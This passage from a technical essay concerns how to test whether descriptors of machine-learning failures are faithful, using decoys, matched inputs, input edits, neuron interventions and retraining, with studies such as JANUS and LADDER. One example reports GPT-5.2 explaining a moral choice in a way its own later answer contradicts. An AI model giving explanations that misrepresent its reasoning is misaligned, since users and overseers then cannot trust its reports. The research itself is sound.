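The classifier that fails "in snow" can show how a descriptor may do only the first of these. Suppose again that photographers stand further back in winter, so animals look small in 80 of 100 snowy photos but in only 20 of 100 others. The classifier errs on 40% of small animals and 5% of large ones, with or without snow:

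| | Small animals | Large animals | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 32 errors in 80 | 1 error in 20 | 33% |
| No snow | 8 errors in 20 | 4 errors in 80 | 12% |

The descriptor "in snow" predicts errors, and will keep predicting them as long as photographers take pictures in which animals in snow appear small. But removing the snow would not correct any errors, because the animal's small size in the image causes them. Even "small" may not describe the network's computation. The network might not measure size at all, and might fail because it relies on fur texture, which isn't visible when the animal covers only a few pixels.

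Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme example, a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights predict failure perfectly, so users would make better decisions with them, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject user performance as a test of faithfulness. They also reject people's opinions of an explanation, since anyone who could tell that it was right would already understand the model. They hold models that their makers call interpretable to the same standard, although Rudin treats such models as their own explanation.

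They also advise against using correct answers to evaluate an explanation, because people then tend to look for the reasons the model should have had. Identifying a failure requires the correct answer, so here the advice has to apply to the later step of explaining the failure. For example, someone who knows that a photo shows a white fox may assume that the fox's colour confused the classifier, because it would confuse a person.

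Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so a critic can always find a case where it is wrong. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For example, reporting that snow causes a fifth of the errors on foxes and none on bears is more useful than giving one verdict on snow. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view, but adds that a check must also be able to refute the explanation.

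### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Two reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for several common tests of explanations that pick out parts of an input. Two of these tests are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the chosen parts)

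sufficiency = s(x) − s(the chosen parts alone)

where s is the model's score for its original answer. A high comprehensiveness is good, since it means that the answer depended on the chosen parts. A low sufficiency is good, since it means that those parts are enough to support the answer.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "great, not bad" a 90% chance of being positive. It gives "great" alone 80%, "not bad" 80%, "great, bad" 40% and "not" alone 30%. If the explanation is "great", its comprehensiveness (the drop in probability when the explanation is removed) is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and its sufficiency (the drop when only the explanation is kept) is also 0.10. If the explanation is "not", the values are 0.50 and 0.60. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so "not" is the better explanation by the first measure and "great" by the second. Jacovi and Goldberg point out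 that tests of this kind rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which "not bad" violates.

Removing snow from photos that a classifier got wrong tests whether those errors depend on snow. Adding snow to photos that it got right tests whether snow is enough to cause new errors. The two tests can give different results.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such tests all count an explanation as faithful if its claim about the model's behaviour is correct, but that different tests depend on different readings of that claim. The choice of test should therefore depend on the explanation's purpose. The researchers discuss the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse. The stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but no rule prescribes a single method for choosing the reasons. A procedure from researchers at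 the bank Wells Fargo compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, and a different profile could produce different reasons.

This argument applies to tests that use only inputs and outputs. There is a deeper disagreement about whether a descriptor must also match the model's internal computation, because it concerns which facts about the model count at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers can't observe the decision process directly, so they use substitutes that rest on different assumptions and lead to conclusions that vary across tasks and models. The thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

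### Six tests, roughly from weakest to strongest

An investigator can apply several tests and then claim only as much as they support:

| Test | How to apply it to "in snow" | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out data | Compare error rates on new photos with and without snow | The pattern is not peculiar to the search set |
| Comparison with decoys | Shuffle the snow labels among the photos and see how large a difference appears | A search this wide would seldom find such a pattern by chance |
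| Comparison of similar inputs | Compare snowy and snowless photos of the same species at the same size | Species and size do not explain the pattern |
| Editing the input | Add snow to a photo or remove it | The edit changes the errors |
| Changing the model | Alter the part that seems to respond to snow | That part can affect the errors |
| Retraining on data chosen by the descriptor | Train on photos in which snow is equally common for every animal | Changing this aspect of the training data reduces the errors |

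The order is only a guide, since a careless edit is worse evidence than a careful comparison.

### Many candidates and few real patterns

Passing a test on held-out data is weaker evidence for a descriptor when more candidates were tested. Suppose an investigator tests 200 useless descriptors at the 5% level, each with a 5% chance of passing. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 will pass. If the investigator tests these ten again at the same level on new, independent data, an average of 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 will pass. Requiring the difference to have the same sign in both tests halves this to 0.25.

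An average of 0.5 false findings still leaves a 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰⁰, or 39%, chance of at least one if the candidates are independent. The tests also reject some real descriptors. If the list also contains five real ones, each with a 50% chance of passing each test, about 1.25 of them will pass both, along with 0.5 useless ones, so more than a quarter of the findings will be false on average.

A stricter second test, which divides the 5% threshold among the ten survivors so that each must pass at 0.5%, lowers the average number of false findings to 0.05 but also rejects more real descriptors. Two tests at 5% would be far too lenient for a search over the 4.1 million combinations of 100 tags, because about 10,000 useless descriptors would pass both.

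Testing on held-out data can't show whether a descriptor names the cause of the failures or only correlates with it. In the example above, "in snow" would pass on any number of new photos taken in the same way.

### How JANUS uses decoys

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for deciding which error patterns to report. It works in five steps:

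1. Fix a list of yes-or-no descriptors before looking at the errors, and divide the examples into a search set and a held-out set.
2. Calculate each descriptor's *lift* on the search set, which is the error rate with the descriptor minus the error rate without it.
3. Make decoys by shuffling a descriptor's yes-or-no labels among the examples. A decoy applies to as many examples as the original but has no real connection with the errors.
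4. Use the decoys to choose a minimum size of lift, and keep the descriptors that reach it.
5. Recalculate the lift of these descriptors on the held-out set. Confirm those that still point the same way, differ by at least 10 percentage points, and have enough examples on both sides.

For the fourth step, JANUS estimates what share of the selected descriptors would be false at a threshold τ:

estimated false share = (L/K) × D(τ) / R(τ)

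Here L is the number of real candidates, K is the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) are the numbers of each that reach the threshold τ. If no real candidate reaches it, the formula uses 1 in place of R(τ). JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this share is at most 10%. In the first experiment below, six of the ten real candidates passed, and there were 200 decoys. At most 12 decoys can have passed, since (10/200) × 12/6 = 0.10 and a thirteenth would have exceeded the limit.

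Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on the errors of Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions. They wrote the first set themselves. Each question asks for a renewal code in a group of linked tables, and the researchers varied properties such as the number of lookups. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 questions concern long documents, although only the shorter ones qualified for this experiment. The last two columns come from simulations, the first with the errors shuffled so that every finding was false, and the second with one real pattern added:

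| Questions | Errors | Candidates | Confirmed | Chance of a false report when no pattern exists | Chance of confirming a real 15-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 58 of 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 66 of 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 59 of 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 3.8% |

The strongest pattern was a long chain of lookups. Claude erred on 65% of questions that took three lookups to get from a project to its code, compared with 7.5% of those that took one. In one error, it returned the vendor found at the first lookup instead of continuing to the code. Repantis and colleagues say that confirming a pattern shows an association, not a cause. But they set the length of the chain themselves, so it probably is a cause of the errors in this experiment. The same result on ordinary questions would be weaker evidence of causation.

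The errors on the two public benchmarks may still follow a pattern despite the zeros, because with this few questions JANUS would usually miss a real difference of 15 points. A difference would have to be roughly 36 to 47 points for JANUS to detect it 80% of the time. The researchers estimate that a 15-point difference between equal-sized groups, with error rates of 40% and 55%, needs about 280 held-out examples to pass the final step 80% of the time, but the experiments had only 60 to 80.

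In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 descriptors had a lift of at least 10 points in either direction on the search set. Only one had a larger lift than 95% of the decoys, and it failed on held-out data, where its lift shrank from −36 points to −5. SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with many errors, found groups in the same benchmark with error rates of 85% to 93%. Someone who looked only at those rates could easily have reported the groups as weaknesses.

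The Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard adjustment for testing many candidates, can make this correction without decoys. It selected the same six descriptors, and none on the public benchmarks. It also produced fewer false reports than decoys did in the simulations, between 1.4% and 1.6% after the held-out check. In a repeat of the simulation on LongBench v2, giving JANUS 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced confirmed false reports from 8.4% to 3.7%.

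### Comparing similar inputs

Decoys address chance correlations, but a descriptor may still pass the test because it is correlated with the real cause. In the snow example, the apparent effect of snow disappears when we compare animals of the same size. We can make this comparison only if someone recorded the size, and snowy photos may also differ in light, sharpness or other properties that nobody measured.

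Testing a descriptor on matched pairs also takes more pairs than people might expect. Suppose an investigator finds 100 pairs of photos that match except for snow. The classifier gets both photos right in 80 pairs, both wrong in eight, only the snowy one wrong in nine, and only the other wrong in three. Only the last 12 pairs show a difference between the two conditions. If snow made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

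Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use similar inputs to test language models' explanations of their own answers. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. A second model first predicts the answer without the explanation and then with it:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

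If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of related cases from real datasets about health, business and ethics. Most pairs differed in at most two recorded features. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger.

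But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the related case wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would not.

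An investigator could test descriptors of failure by checking whether they help people predict the model's errors on related inputs. This would test only prediction, because a correct guess about the model's next answer doesn't show which computation produced it.

### Editing the input

Editing an input can separate properties that always occur together in real data. For example, adding snow to a summer photo of an animal can test whether snow makes the classifier fail, without a matching winter photo. The edit must not change the correct answer, or anything besides the snow that could affect the classifier. A program that paints in snow may also blur the animal's outline, and the blur could cause the error.

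Unrealistic edits are a common problem. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, some of the results were medically inconsistent. A model's errors on such cases may be a poor guide to its errors on real ones, so the researchers used records from the original data instead.

A control edit can account for some side effects. Suppose that removing snow corrects 12 of 40 errors, and that repainting the same area with a similar amount of snow corrects four. The difference is eight, so the absence of snow itself seems to correct about 20% of the errors. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for this kind of graded answer. The investigator should also apply both edits to photos that the classifier got right, because an edit that corrects eight errors and creates eight new ones leaves the total unchanged.

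### Changing the model

A successful edit shows that a property affects the errors but not where in the network the effect occurs. To locate it, the investigator has to change the model. For example, when Sutton and colleagues increased SOAP's cut-off radius, a condition on cell shape disappeared from the rule for its errors.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a more precise change for testing claims such as "this neuron represents years". A language model reads "The year after 1998 is" and should continue with 1999. The investigator replaces the neuron's value with the value it has when the model reads "The year after 1985 is". If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now continue with 1986. To study failures, the investigator could take the neuron's value from an input the model gets right and see whether it corrects the model's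 answer to a similar input it gets wrong.

Another useful check is to replace a network's learned weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites earlier work on explanation methods that give the same output even after this replacement. Such methods can't be explaining anything the network learned.

Tests that change a network's internals can also be misleading. Replacing a neuron's value may put the network in a state that no real input produces. It may also correct an answer through a mechanism that played no part in the original error, as with the repairs to lexical task heads. If several neurons carry the same information, changing one may have no effect even though the network uses that information.

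#### Cues that nobody suspects

All these tests start from a candidate descriptor, but the property that matters may not be among the candidates. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. The researchers used hand and knee X-rays and dog photos. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a network could learn to rely on it.

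They confirmed this reliance by adding the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and measuring how often it switched to the cue's class. They called a network *spurious* if it switched more than 85% of the time, and *normal* if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They therefore knew which networks relied on a cue, which investigators of ordinary models don't know.

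Four methods that highlight the important parts of an image usually highlighted a visible tag when the network relied on it. But they often highlighted the tag when the network ignored it as well. The researchers compared each highlighted image with one that marked only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 is identical. For the dog photos, the results were:

| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
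|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With plain gradients, the tag stood out slightly more for the network that ignored it. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Some saw explanations and others saw only predictions, and one group knew about possible false cues while the other did not. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on a cue:

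| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad highlights | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people clearly rejected the faulty classifiers only when they had been told what to look for and were using TCAV. Among people who knew nothing about the cues, explanations did lower the median rating from 4 to 3. But those shown influential training images also gave normal classifiers a 3, so their lower rating of the faulty ones reflected general caution.

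*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same problem, and argues that some may be effective for detecting unknown cues. But detecting a difference between two networks does not by itself produce a descriptor, because a person still has to recognise what the difference is.

### Retraining on data chosen by the descriptor

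If a classifier misses collapsed lungs because it relies on chest drains, training it on data where drains are no guide to the diagnosis should help. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, combine such a test with an automatic search for descriptors:

1. The program finds sentences in captions or medical reports that match what distinguishes the images a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.
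2. A language model reads the sentences and suggests properties that the classifier may rely on, without seeing any images.
3. The program estimates which images have each property and compares the classifier's accuracy with and without it.
4. For each suspected property, it retrains the last layer of the classifier on data balanced for that property. For a new image, it uses the version whose property fits the image best.

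LADDER found that a classifier recognised about 98% of collapsed lungs in X-rays with a chest drain but only 31% in those without one. The next table gives accuracy on the weakest group in five datasets, before and after retraining. It also includes JTT, an older method that uses a first round of training, not a list of named properties, to pick the examples that should count for more:

| Dataset | Weakest group | Before | JTT | LADDER |
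|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst combination of bird and background | 69.1% | 84.5% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Worst combination of hair colour and gender | 62.2% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| NIH chest X-rays | Collapsed lung, no drain | 60.3% | 70.4% | 76.2% |
| RSNA mammograms | Cancer, no calcifications | 69.8% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| VinDr mammograms | Abnormality, no calcifications | 45.6% | 66.1% | 82.5% |

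The starting figure for X-rays without a drain is 60.3% here but 31% in the earlier comparison, perhaps because that comparison relied on LADDER's own estimates of which X-rays had a drain.

The gains support the descriptors and suggest that the original last layer made poor use of the information from earlier layers. Only the last layer changed, so the earlier layers must already have held enough information to recognise many collapsed lungs without a drain.

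But giving extra weight to a neglected group can help whatever the reason for the neglect. Without starting from named properties, JTT gained 10 points on the chest X-rays, where LADDER gained 16, and 25 points on CelebA, where LADDER gained 27. LADDER did much better than JTT on the mammograms, which is stronger evidence for its descriptors, although the two methods differ in other ways. A more direct control would repeat LADDER's retraining with useless descriptors that apply to the same number of images. If accuracy on the weakest group rose just as much, LADDER's gain would not be evidence that its descriptors were right.

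### When different descriptors predict equally well

Two descriptors may predict failure equally well because they select nearly the same inputs. Of the six patterns that JANUS confirmed, five involve long chains of lookups, and Repantis and colleagues treat these as one pattern rather than five. Their published error rates make it possible to check what each added condition contributes. There were 80 questions with long chains, and each condition below applied to 40 of them:

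| Condition added to "long chain" | Error rate with it | Error rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| The question names a staff badge, not a project | 72.5% | 57.5% |
| Other rows contain similar names | 62.5% | 67.5% |
| The tables appear as running text | 57.5% | 72.5% |

The descriptor "long chain and similar names" passed every step of JANUS because it contains "long chain". Among questions with long chains, those with similar names had slightly fewer errors. With 40 questions in each group, even the 15-point differences could be due to chance, so "long chain" alone is the better description for now.

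When neither descriptor contains the other, the investigator should look at the inputs that fit only one of them. Suppose that "long question" and "many steps" either both apply or both fail to apply to 900 of 1,000 questions. Only the other 100 can help determine which descriptor better predicts failure. If the model fails on 30% of long questions with few steps and on 10% of short questions with many steps, length is the better predictor. If there are too few such questions, the investigator can write more.

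Two descriptors can also have the same AUROC but predict different failures. In that case, a failure model that uses both should do better on held-out data than a model that uses only one. If it doesn't, the descriptors probably carry much the same information, and the investigator can keep whichever is easier to measure.

Sometimes no available data will separate two descriptors. It is then best to report both without ranking them, which is also the recommendation that comes with the impossibility result for correlated features, and to make no claim about which one is the cause. Two explanations that predict failures equally well may still describe different computations. Jacovi and Goldberg find that many tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But a classifier that relies on fur texture and one that relies on outlines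 could both fail on exactly the same small animals.

### Repeating the tests after an update

Some descriptors still apply when the model changes. Ghosh and colleagues tested classifiers with two architectures and several kinds of pretraining, and LADDER identified similar properties for most of them, such as chest drains in X-rays and oceans or bamboo forests behind birds. These classifiers were trained for the final task on the same data, so they could learn the same shortcuts. We shouldn't expect the same result if the training data, instructions or tools change.

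A successful repair can also make a descriptor outdated, as replacing t with τ did to the warning about iodides. If retraining stops a classifier from relying on drains, a warning based on "no drain" will send doctors to check the wrong X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues also report that earlier repair methods improved the weakest group but made errors more common in others. After a repair, the investigator therefore has to repeat the search for descriptors as well as retest the old one.

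The new test should use new inputs, because two models often fail on the same questions. If a descriptor looked good because a few questions in the old held-out set happened to be hard, it may look good again on those questions with the new model. Even if the descriptor passes on new questions, the failures it describes may have a different cause in the new model, so an engineer who plans to repair that model should also repeat the edits and the changes to the model.
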